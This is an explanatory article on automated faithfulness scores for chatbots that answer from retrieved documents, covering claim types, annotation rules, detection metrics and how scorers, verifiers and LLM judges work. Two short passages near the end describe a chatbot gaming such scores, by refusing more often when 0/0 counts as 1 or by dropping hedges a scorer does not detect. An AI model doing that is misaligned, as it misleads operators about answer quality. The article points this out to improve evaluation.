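# Automated faithfulness metrics for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents

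## Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, and what faithfulness means

A retrieval-grounded chatbot is a language model that receives passages fetched for each question and an instruction to answer from them. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and a chatbot built this way a RAG system. Organisations commonly use RAG systems for customer support, company policy, public services and medical literature, when they already have the documents and want people to get answers without reading them all.

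A faithfulness metric is an automated score for how well a chatbot's answers stay within the retrieved passages. It is meant to catch answers that restate what the passages contain but then add a conclusion the passages do not support. Readers can easily miss this error because the unsupported conclusion has the same tone as the rest of the answer and often appears beside the same citation.

The technique takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million pieces, and trained the search component and the generator together. Most later systems skip the joint training. Es, James and colleagues (2023) note in *Ragas*, which introduced an early faithfulness metric, that adding the retrieved text to the input of an ordinary language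 model can also work well.

### From question to cited answer

GOV.UK Chat, which answers from published government guidance, is a convenient running example. The British government added it to its public app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record from before the launch, describes an index of roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages, split along the pages' own headings. Other systems split documents by length. Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of searching medical abstracts in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using chunks of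 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They let neighbouring chunks overlap by 50 tokens to limit the damage when a relevant sentence falls across a boundary.

When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Bal and Puhan fetched ten chunks per question. In one variant, the search first returned thirty, and a second model assessed each one together with the question and kept the best ten. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat also weights results by document type, to favour current and relevant pages, and uses a routing step to separate real questions from greetings and requests for advice.

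The system then places the retrieved passages, called the context, in the model's prompt with the question and some instructions. Bal and Puhan's prompt numbers the passages and tells the model to use no other information, to give a numbered citation for each claim, and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources." when the passages don't contain enough evidence. GOV.UK Chat's instructions include a request to ignore the model's training data.

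That is only a request, though. Nothing in the ordinary design stops the model from drawing on what it learned in training (papers call this "parametric knowledge"), even in the middle of a sentence. Lewis and colleagues could observe this because their system assigned each generated word a probability of having come from each document. When asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, the system favored one document as it began the title of a novel. After the first word of the title, that preference faded, and the model finished the title without relying on any specific document. The same generator, given only "The Sun" and no retrieved documents, also completed the title as "The Sun Also Rises".

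*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes different ways that systems produce citations. Some systems write the answer without documents and then search for evidence to attach. Some write from retrieved documents but find the citations in a second, independent search. In both cases, the citation cannot show where a sentence came from, because the system finds the citation after writing the sentence. Other systems, including Bal and Puhan's, have the model write citations as it answers. These citations may reflect what the model used, but this is not guaranteed.

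### Why operators want answers from the documents

Operators accept the extra machinery of retrieval largely because the facts they deal with change. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 political posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked it who held each post, once using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once using a 2018 copy. It named the right leader for 2016 in 70% of answers with the older copy and the right leader for 2018 in 68% with the newer one, without any retraining in between. GOV.UK Chat also relies on being able to update its documents, and its index receives a new copy of a page each time an editor publishes or updates one. An archived government page, *GOV.UK Chat*, gives these frequent updates as the reason retrieval is better than fine-tuning, which would mean training the model further on the guidance.

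Someone also has to be able to check the answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, a system for detecting unsupported claims, give the example of a customer asking whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so an answer based on a model's training data is poor evidence even when it is right. If only the retrieved documents count as evidence, a person can verify every claim by reading them. Users seem to value this. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, and says users appreciated the features that made it easy to double-check an answer at its source.

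### A leave policy in three passages

Take an invented company chatbot. An employee asks what happens to unused leave, and the search returns three passages:

- P1: "Employees may carry over up to five unused days of annual leave."
- P2: "Carried-over days expire on 31 March."
- P3: "Part-time staff accrue leave in proportion to hours worked."

The chatbot gives an answer in four parts:

- (a) You may carry over five days.
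- (b) They expire at the end of March.
- (c) A half-time employee can therefore carry over two and a half days.
- (d) Any further unused days are paid out.

P1 to P3 are the context, and each part of the answer is a claim, meaning a single self-contained statement that a reader can check on its own. Claim (b) meets this definition only once "they" is replaced with "carried-over days". A claim is supported if a reader could establish it from the context. P1 supports (a) and P2 supports (b). No passage mentions payment, so (d) has no support. Claim (c) draws on P1 and P3 but requires an inference that neither states, and it is harder to decide whether the passages justify that inference.

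### Faithful and wrong, correct and unfaithful

Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is the degree to which the context supports an answer's claims, whether or not those claims are true. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context. Correctness is agreement with the facts, or with a reference answer that stands in for them, whatever the context contains. Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is about this second sense.

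Suppose the company raised its limit to eight days last week and nobody has updated the index. Claim (a) is now faithful but wrong. Lewis and colleagues' test shows the same problem on a larger scale. Answers drawn from the 2016 Wikipedia were right 70% of the time when scored against the leaders of 2016, but only 4% of the time when scored against those of 2018. Retrieval can even spoil an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. *FAITH* (2026) calls this "misleading override", where the model first gives the correct answer, then receives passages that contradict it and answers incorrectly. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer of this kind can still have a correct citation, because the cited document does contain the false statement.

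Suppose the payroll department does pay out surplus days, under a rule in a document that the search did not return. Claim (d) is then correct but unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A model summarising a news article about the race for London mayor dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. Lewis and colleagues found that their question-answering system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, though some of those answers may have relied on clues in the documents rather than on memory alone. They counted this as a strength, and it is one for a general question-answering system. But for a chatbot whose users expect to verify each statement, an unsupported answer is a problem even when it happens to be correct.

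In practice, the boundary between faithfulness and accuracy depends on what an operator counts as the facts. The Government Digital Service scores groundedness and factual accuracy separately. A grounded answer must strictly follow the *retrieved* content, while the facts in an accurate answer must be supported by GOV.UK sources in general. A fact that appears somewhere on the site, but not in the passages retrieved for that question, can therefore pass on accuracy and fail on groundedness. The service's headline figure of 90% accuracy comes from judging answers against the standards of published guidance, so it is not a faithfulness score.

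The distinction also limits what an outsider can conclude from a bad answer. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister. This was incorrect, because a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value and tax may be due. Whether the answer was also unfaithful depends on which chunks the model had received. There are two possible faults, which need different repairs. The model may have ignored a passage that stated the rule, or the search may have returned passages about some other kind of gift, which the model then reported accurately.

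### Contradicted and baseless claims

If claim (b) had put the expiry date at the end of June, it would be a contradicted claim, one that conflicts with the context, in this case with P2. Claim (d) is a baseless claim, one that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

Contradictions can be small. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported spans, includes an example about ultrasound scans. The passage recommended 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures. Baseless claims were much more common than contradictions in the collection, especially in question answering. Niu and colleagues divide baseless claims into outright fabrications and subtler cases in which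 the model extends the passages with inferred details. Unsupported inferences are of this subtler kind, because they start from something in the context and go further than the context allows.

LITRG found what appears to be an example. A user with a pension of £33,000 asks whether they have to repay the winter fuel payment, and the chatbot replies with an unqualified no. The charge depends on *total* taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, and the user mentioned only the pension. The chatbot gives the right threshold, and £33,000 is below it, but it assumes that the user has no other income. Later in the reply it does suggest checking total income, though some users may not read that far.

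Older papers, following Maynez and colleagues, use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination for roughly this division. The match is loose because Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. In their study, one model's summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, when the article mentioned him only as a candidate. They classed the error as intrinsic because it recombined names and offices already in the article, although the article neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim.

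The distinction between contradicted and baseless claims affects automated scores. In DeepEval, a widely available evaluation toolkit, a claim passes if it does not contradict the context, so (d) passes. It fails under Es and colleagues' definition because nobody could infer it from P1 to P3. Bal and Puhan used DeepEval to compare five search methods, which had faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902. As a lower bound, they also ran the model with no passages, so that it answered from memory. This condition scored 0.978, the highest in the study. They explain that with no context there was nothing to contradict. Under a rule that required support, every claim in those answers would have failed.

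Researchers disagree about whether a claim with no basis in the source should count as an error when it is true. Maynez and colleagues accepted factual additions in summaries, because background knowledge can make a summary better. Niu and colleagues were stricter. If the source did not mention credit cards, their annotators marked a statement that a restaurant takes them as a hallucination, whether or not it was true, with an extra tag for users who want to be more lenient. They chose this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly because the knowledge stored in a model goes out of date. More than 90% of the extrinsic additions that Maynez and colleagues examined were false, which gives this reasoning some support, though the summarisers of 2020 were far weaker than current models. For a chatbot that answers from policy documents, the stricter rule seems right in any case,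 because the user cannot tell the true additions from the false ones without doing the research that the chatbot was supposed to save.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Researchers test a detector of unsupported claims by comparing its flags with human labels. For example, Yu and colleagues report results on 408 relabelled answers from RAGTruth. In this test, the detector flags whole answers, and a flag is correct if the answer contains at least one unsupported claim.

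Precision is the share of flagged answers that deserved the flag. Theirs was 0.845, so about 15 flags in every 100 were false alarms.

Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector flagged. Here it was 0.718, so the detector missed about 28 of every 100 bad answers. Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a detector that flags more answers catches more bad ones but also wrongly flags more good ones.

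F1 combines them in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.845 \times 0.718}{0.845 + 0.718} \approx 0.776$$

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of bad answers in the test set. In the original RAGTruth labels, 43.1% of answers contain a hallucination. A useless detector that flags every answer would therefore have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.431 and an F1 of about 0.60.

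AUC applies to detectors that output a suspicion score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unsupported item higher than a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two unsupported claims get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported claims get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim, the detector orders five correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), for an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC does not depend on the threshold an operator sets for raising an alarm, so it does not help in choosing one.

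## Where citing ends and inferring begins

A chatbot that repeats P1 is citing it. If it concludes from P1 and P3 that a half-time employee can carry over two and a half days, it is making an inference, and whether that inference counts as supported depends on how much a reader may add to what the passages state. Anyone who builds a faithfulness metric has to decide this, either in a set of labels or in the wording of a prompt, and the decision can change the score a great deal.

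### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the most careful published definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim *s* is attributable to passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

The test applies to the self-contained form of a claim, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The test also needs a date, because whether a claim such as "he died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is made.

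In this example the source gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968), but not his age. The claim still passes because the reader can work out his age from the dates, so the test allows more than restatement. But annotators must not make assumptions beyond what the text conveys, and they fail an answer that is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context.

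The same idea can be put in logical terms. Let *C* be the retrieved passages and *G* the general knowledge that any reader has, such as the meanings of words, arithmetic and the calendar. A claim *s* is supported when

$$C \cup G \models s$$

which means that *s* is true in every situation where all of *C* and *G* are true. It is contradicted when $C \cup G \models \neg s$, and baseless when neither holds. Everyday language is too loose for actual proofs, so a hearer and a level of confidence are more practical, but the formula suggests a useful check: try to describe a situation in which every passage is true and the claim is false.

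If an employee has eight unused days, "You can carry over only five" follows from P1, as long as "up to five" sets a limit, which is how anyone would read it. "You lose the other three" is consistent with the passages but not supported by them, because a company could pay out surplus days while P1, P2 and P3 all remained true. The same applies to claim (d), that further unused days are paid out, because another company with the same three rules might cancel them.

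Claim (c) fails too. P3 covers how quickly part-time staff earn leave, and P1 caps how much leave employees can carry over. To get two and a half days, the model has to apply P3's proportional rule to P1's cap, a step no passage supports. P1 makes no exception for part-time staff, so a strict reader could even say it contradicts (c).

### From quotation to model memory

The table arranges claims about leave by how far they move from the passages.

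| Relation to the passages | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Carried-over days expire on 31 March." | P2, word for word |
| Paraphrase | "Carried-over days run out at the end of March." | P2 |
| Entailed by one passage | "With eight unused days you can carry over only five." | P1 |
| Entailed by several passages together | "No more than five carried-over days can expire on 31 March." | P1 and P2 |
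| Entailed with common knowledge | "Carried-over days are gone by 1 April." | P2 and the calendar |
| Plausible extrapolation | "You lose the other three." | P1 and a guess about the company |
| Model memory | "Any further unused days are paid out." | Nothing in the context |

Everything down to "entailed with common knowledge" is supported, and the last two rows are baseless.

Support for a claim is easy to overlook when it is spread over several passages. Yu and colleagues give the example of a subscription service that states its rules for extending a free trial in three sentences. One restricts the extension to the free-trial plan, another restricts eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and a third sets the length at seven days. Together, the three sentences imply that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of the trial, but a checker that reads them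 two at a time finds no support for that claim.

Common knowledge is harder to deal with because its limits are unclear. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is simple, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, which the source confirms for only one of them.

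The leave policy raises a similar problem. Whether "You can't use carried-over days for a summer holiday" is true depends not only on the calendar but also on when the company's leave year starts, which no passage states. If it starts in January, the claim is true. If it starts in April, days carried over on 1 April last until the following 31 March, so they can be used for a holiday in July.

*HIRAG* (Jiao, Tan et al., 2025), which presents a method for training models to answer from documents, distinguishes two ways of going beyond a direct statement. Explicit document reasoning combines statements from the documents, while implicit document reasoning also uses the model's own knowledge. In the paper's example of implicit reasoning, a document states that mammals have some characteristic, the question is whether monkeys have it, and the model supplies the fact that monkeys are mammals.

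That is harmless, since any reader can supply the same fact. But their definition doesn't limit what the model may add. A model that has learned that many employers cancel leftover leave could also reach "you lose the other three" by implicit reasoning. This may not matter much when training a model to give more correct answers, but for faithfulness it matters a lot whether every reader has the extra premise or only the model does.

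*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses another scale, which describes how a sentence came from its source. Annotators traced about 5,200 sentences to their source sentences and labelled each link as quotation, compression (paraphrase or summary), inference, or other. They agreed more on which sentences were the source (Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 to 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than on the type of link (0.49 to 0.62). The "inference" label also covers expansion and generalisation, so a sentence labelled this way may or may not be supported.

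### How published schemes draw the line

Yu and colleagues label each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. Any claim that is not entailed counts against the answer, even if it is true.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a collection of answers in which each sentence is labelled Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supported and Supplementary sentences both count as faithful. The guidelines reserve Supplementary for remarks that do not pertain to the question, such as a statement that the answer is based on the model's understanding of the article. An extra fact about the topic is Not Mentioned. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg says there were over 50,000 casualties. The article says only that the battle had the most casualties of the war, so the sentence counts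 as unfaithful.

Chen and colleagues' guidelines also contain a workable rule for general knowledge. Annotators can accept claims derived from the article by arithmetic or reasoning, and they can look up general terms and concepts. They cannot use information about specific events, dates or people unless it is in the article. Under this rule, annotators can rely on "monkeys are mammals" but not on "this company cancels leftover leave".

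The rule is strict about names. One article refers to "Docter", who defended making a fifth Toy Story film. The answer calls him Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, and the expected label is Not Mentioned. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, also count it as an error when a summary changes "Biden" to "Joe Biden".

Annotators sometimes disagree about such cases. Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two experts, both co-authors of the paper. In question answering, most of the disagreements about support involved names. For example, an answer said "John Mayer" where the key sentence of the source said only "Mayer". The annotators accepted these answers, but the experts did not. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, the annotators scored 0.76 with each other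 and 0.54 with the experts. Completing a famous person's name is rarely dangerous, so an operator whose score drops should check whether the new failures are of this kind.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a collection of annotated summaries, try to separate the harmless additions from the harmful ones. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they have two labels for grey areas:

- "Questionable" is for cases where people may disagree about whether there is a hallucination at all.
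- "Benign" is for a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome, because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it.

An addition that does not contradict the passage counts as unwanted only if it is also non-factual, so the label depends on whether the claim is true. Claim (d) could be benign at a company that pays out surplus leave and unwanted at one that doesn't, and an annotator who has only P1 to P3 cannot tell which kind of company it is. The grey labels also reduce agreement between annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes, but 0.58 when labels were grouped as consistent (including benign), questionable and unwanted.

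Where the line is drawn can change how models rank. In Bao and colleagues' results, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, which put the model fourth of ten. When questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model fell to joint seventh. The summaries were chosen for being difficult, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use.

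Automated judges can be more lenient still. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering on company documents, has a judge prompt that counts common knowledge as supported and gives half credit to a claim when the passages contain related evidence but do not fully confirm it. Applied to the four-part leave answer, this would probably give full credit to (a) and (b), half to (c) and none to (d):

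$$\frac{2 + 0.5 \times 1}{4} = 0.625$$

A strict scorer would give 0.5. DeepEval, which fails only contradicted claims, would give 1.0 if it treated (c) as baseless. Half credit works especially poorly for unsupported inferences because they always start from something in the passages, so a judge can nearly always find related evidence for them.

Under DeepEval's rule, Bal and Puhan's uniformly high scores are evidence only that contradictions were rare. Bal and Puhan went further and took the scores as a sign that a well-written prompt suppresses hallucination.

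### The argument for strict scoring

The argument for counting every addition as a fault has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The documents are the authority on the questions the chatbot answers.
2. A reader must be able to check every claim by reading the retrieved documents.
3. A claim that goes beyond those documents does not have their authority, and reading them cannot confirm it.
4. Any such claim is therefore a fault, even if it happens to be true.

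Yu and colleagues give essentially the first two premises as their reasons for scoring answers against the context alone. The first is convincing for a leave policy or a subscription plan, where the company's documents largely determine the answer. It is weaker for a medical question, where no single document settles the answer. The second premise is about what readers can do, and it does not rule out deduction, because an employee can check "with eight days you can carry over only five" about as easily as P1 itself.

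The argument works if "beyond" in the third premise means beyond what follows from the documents, and it then excludes extrapolation and model memory. If "beyond" means beyond the documents' wording, the premise is false, because a reader can use the documents to confirm many claims that they never state.

Whether an LLM judge accepts inferences can greatly change how many claims it flags. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. One LLM judge, told to flag any claim that the conversation did not directly state, flagged 35.2% on average. A second judge, told to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

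The second judge had other advantages, including a medical reference database and an instruction to look for support in every section of the extracted facts, so the new rule about inference does not explain the whole drop. The judge and the humans could also have similar averages without flagging the same claims. Even so, a rule that treats medical vocabulary as hallucination is clearly useless for this task.

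Vachhani and colleagues are less clear about where acceptable inference ends. They accept "likely" peptic ulcer disease as an inference from burning stomach pain and antacid use. Their example of overreach is a note that records a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history. That note contradicts the patient's report, so the example does not show how they would judge a diagnosis that is plausible but premature.

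Ferracane and colleagues use the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that the conversation makes plausible without direct evidence. In one case, GPT-4 summarised an argument between two people about who would collect Johnny from kindergarten, and called him "their son". The researchers think such guesses may be reasonable in casual conversation, but are more cautious about medicine, where inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar has more serious consequences than inferring a family relationship. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors they found in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, both from 2023, compared with 1% for BART, an older summariser.

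The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider who the reader is. A doctor who was present at the consultation can judge whether "likely peptic ulcer disease" is a fair conclusion, but a patient asking a chatbot about the same symptoms usually cannot.

### Marking an inference as an inference

The main objection to strict scoring is that users often need conclusions that take several steps. For example, an employee with eight unused days of leave wants to know in December whether to book three of them before the year ends. An answer that only quotes P1 and P2 leaves the employee to work out what to do. Bao and colleagues note that users often value what a model adds through reasoning, and Vachhani and colleagues warn that penalising valid inference may lead developers to train their models to avoid it.

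Much of this objection disappears once strict scoring accepts everything that follows from the passages. What remains are the questions that the passages don't settle, such as what happens to the other three days. Here the chatbot can still be useful if it marks its inference as one:

> You can carry over five days. The policy I was given doesn't cover the other three, so you may lose them. I'd check with HR before the end of the year.

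The first sentence follows from P1. The second describes a loss only as possible, and a reader can verify it by reading all three passages. Claim (c) can be repaired similarly: "If the limit is reduced in proportion to hours, as accrual is, a half-time employee could carry over two and a half days." With the "if", this is arithmetic. In both cases the marking replaces an unsupported claim with a weaker one that the passages support, so even a strict scorer can accept it without an exemption.

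*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) proposes a similar approach for knowledge graphs, or databases of linked facts. The database would label each derived statement with the method that produced it, a confidence level and a trace to its premises, and would keep it distinct from statements people entered directly. The trace is probably the most useful of these for a chatbot, because an employee who reads "the policy doesn't cover the other three" knows what to ask HR, but would learn very little from "probably" alone.

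Marking an inference only helps the score if the scorer detects the marking. Yu and colleagues report that their own system sometimes treats a hedged statement in the source as equivalent to a firmer one in the answer. A chatbot scored this way could drop its hedges without penalty.

Chatbots drop a source's hedges often enough to matter. When Yu and colleagues rechecked the RAGTruth answers, they added 3,540 error spans that the original annotations had missed, and 17.5% of these were inferences stated as fact. One source, discussing whether a fraternity and others could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, said they would need to establish damages, but the answer stated that the fraternity could not demonstrate financial harm. Another 38.6% were unsupported generalisations. For example, one source described a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer called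 it a "common route".

### Whether models infer from the right passages

If chatbots are allowed to infer, it matters whether they infer from the right material. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested this with guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short, structured treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They wrote 33 questions: 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes/no and 5 open-ended. Each question came with three different contexts:

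- the three passages that best matched the question, which contained the answer;
- the same passages mixed with misleading ones;
- only plausible passages that did not contain the answer.

This made 99 test cases. Potluri and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether they needed no, light or heavy reasoning. Each model had to give an answer and a short explanation. Accuracy measured whether the multiple-choice and yes/no answers matched the correct ones. A separate "inference score", from 0 to 1, gave an LLM judge's confidence that the retrieved passages supported the model's reasoning.

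Accuracy and inference scores often diverged. Of the 18 models in the published results, 13 had perfect accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but their inference scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 22% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the yes/no questions right, yet it had the third-highest inference score, 0.88. It may have reasoned from the passages and still reached the wrong answers, or it may have given its answers in a form that the exact-match scoring did not accept. The second explanation is quite likely, because guessing should get about half of the yes/no questions right.

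There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. Three models have a yes/no accuracy of 0.875, which is impossible with 10 questions, or with 30 if all three contexts are counted, so the models were apparently not all scored on the same set. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Potluri and colleagues used three levels of reasoning and three kinds of context, but they do not publish separate scores for each level or kind. Their study therefore gives only limited evidence on whether performance falls as the reasoning gets harder. That evidence comes from a review by a psychologist certified in the therapy and a psychiatrist with experience of trauma care, who found that some models answered every control question correctly but none did so for the reasoning questions.

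The mistakes they describe were in grey areas of the guidelines. For example, many models said that a therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't give specific feedback at that point, though they can comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The reviewers thought this mistake was understandable and suggested that a model could make it in a test but still give suitable feedback in a real session.

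## How a faithfulness score is computed

Most faithfulness scores follow a procedure that Es and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the answer into claims, a checker tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim, and the score is the share of claims that are supported. Each step can be done in different ways, and tools that report a score under the same name don't all compute it the same way.

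### Splitting, checking and dividing

Es and colleagues first give a language model the question and the answer, and ask it to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. A second prompt contains the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then answers yes or no to whether the passages support it. If *S* is the set of statements and *V* is the set that got a yes, the score is

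$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) also describes a parser that extracts the verdicts from the model's written reply so that software can count them.

For the leave-policy answer, the split should produce claims (a) to (d). The passages support (a) and (b) but not (d), so the score depends on (c), the claim about half-time employees:

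$$F = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5 \ \text{ if the checker rejects (c)}, \qquad F = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \ \text{ if it accepts (c)}$$

The prompt contains no rule about inferences, so the result depends on the model that does the checking. With a pass mark of 0.7, the answer passes only if that model counts inferences as supported. Even then, the answer includes (d), which has no basis at all.

The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. Suppose it divides (a) into "employees may carry over unused leave" and "the limit is five days". The passages support both claims, so with (c) rejected, the score rises from 2/4 to 3/5 even though the chatbot's answer has not changed.

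Splitting can also change a claim's meaning by dropping words, so Yu and colleagues designed their splitter to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". For example, the passages support the conditional version of (c), which begins "If the limit is reduced in proportion to hours". If the splitter drops that clause, the checker receives something very close to (c), and the answer's score falls because of a claim it didn't make.

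The splitter's input also matters. Es and colleagues include the question, which helps with an answer such as "Yes, up to five" that can't be checked on its own. Yu and colleagues provide only the answer, withholding the passages so that they cannot influence how the model words the claims.

Refusals don't fit the formula well. "The policy doesn't cover payment for unused days" is true of P1 to P3, but a checker won't find a passage that states it. A plain "I can't answer that" may contain no claims, which makes the score 0/0. If the software treats 0/0 as 1, a chatbot can raise its average by refusing more often. If the software treats it as 0, correct refusals look like fabrications. It seems better to leave refusals out of the average and report how many there were.

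Es and colleagues tested their procedure on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022, after the training data of their model, GPT-3.5, ended. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with access to the page and one without. Human annotators chose the more faithful answer of each pair, and the procedure gave that answer the higher score 95% of the time. When ChatGPT instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings agreed with the annotators 72% of the time. When it picked the more faithful answer directly, it agreed with them 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

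This was good evidence that splitting helped a 2023 model, but the test was easy in one respect, because an answer written without the page is likely to differ from it in many places. An error is harder to detect when a chatbot quotes two passages correctly and then adds one unsupported conclusion, and the test contained no pairs designed to check this.

### Entailment models, trained verifiers and LLM judges

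The yes-or-no verdicts can come from any model that compares a claim with a text. The three main kinds differ in their inputs, outputs and cost.

An entailment model takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and baseless claims. One early system, SummaC, compared sentences of a summary with sentences of the source and combined the results. Each comparison takes little compute, but an answer of ten sentences and a context of a hundred require a thousand comparisons. Comparing single sentences also misses claims that follow only from several sentences together, such as those that need both P1 and P2.

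A trained verifier is a model that developers have trained specifically to judge whether a document supports a claim. It usually takes a longer piece of text than a sentence and returns one support score. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe how several of them came about:

- AlignScore learned from a range of tasks that involve deciding whether two texts agree, and it checks a document chunk by chunk.
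- MiniCheck's developers had too few human-labelled errors to train on, so they had GPT-4 write artificial ones.
- HHEM, from the software company Vectara, learned partly from the training portion of RAGTruth. Vectara has not published the rest of its training details.

LettuceDetect reads the passages and the answer, then marks the words in the answer that look unsupported. The marks show a reviewer which words to check but, as Yu and colleagues point out, not which passage to check them against. HHEM's single score is even less informative, since a low value could mean either that the claim contradicts the passages or that they don't mention it.

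Verifiers are usually small enough to run on an operator's own machine. Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, offers the verifier HHEM as a free replacement for the language model in the checking step. Ragas runs HHEM on a CPU by default.

An LLM judge is a general language model given a prompt that describes the task. It can read the whole context, accept a detailed rule about inferences, and return a label, a quotation or an explanation. The operator pays for each use, but the amounts can be small. Bal and Puhan spent about $11 to generate 1,500 answers with GPT-4o mini and score them on four metrics, about 0.7 cents per answer. Time may matter more than money, since their experiment took about five and a half hours, most of it spent waiting for replies during the scoring.

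Tamber and colleagues compared verifiers and LLM judges on four collections of summaries with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a checker flags and the share of clean summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the four collections, and the last column gives each LLM's better result from two prompts.

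| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | undisclosed | 72.1% | 76.2% |

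The small verifiers here do better when they check one claim at a time, while the larger models do better when they read the whole summary. So the large advantage of splitting that Es and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 doesn't seem to hold for stronger judges, at least when the task is only to decide whether a summary contains an error. The LLMs had different prompts in the two columns, however, so splitting may not explain all of the difference in their results. HHEM's and GPT-4o's whole-summary results are also a little too low, because researchers had used both models to pick the difficult articles in one of the collections.

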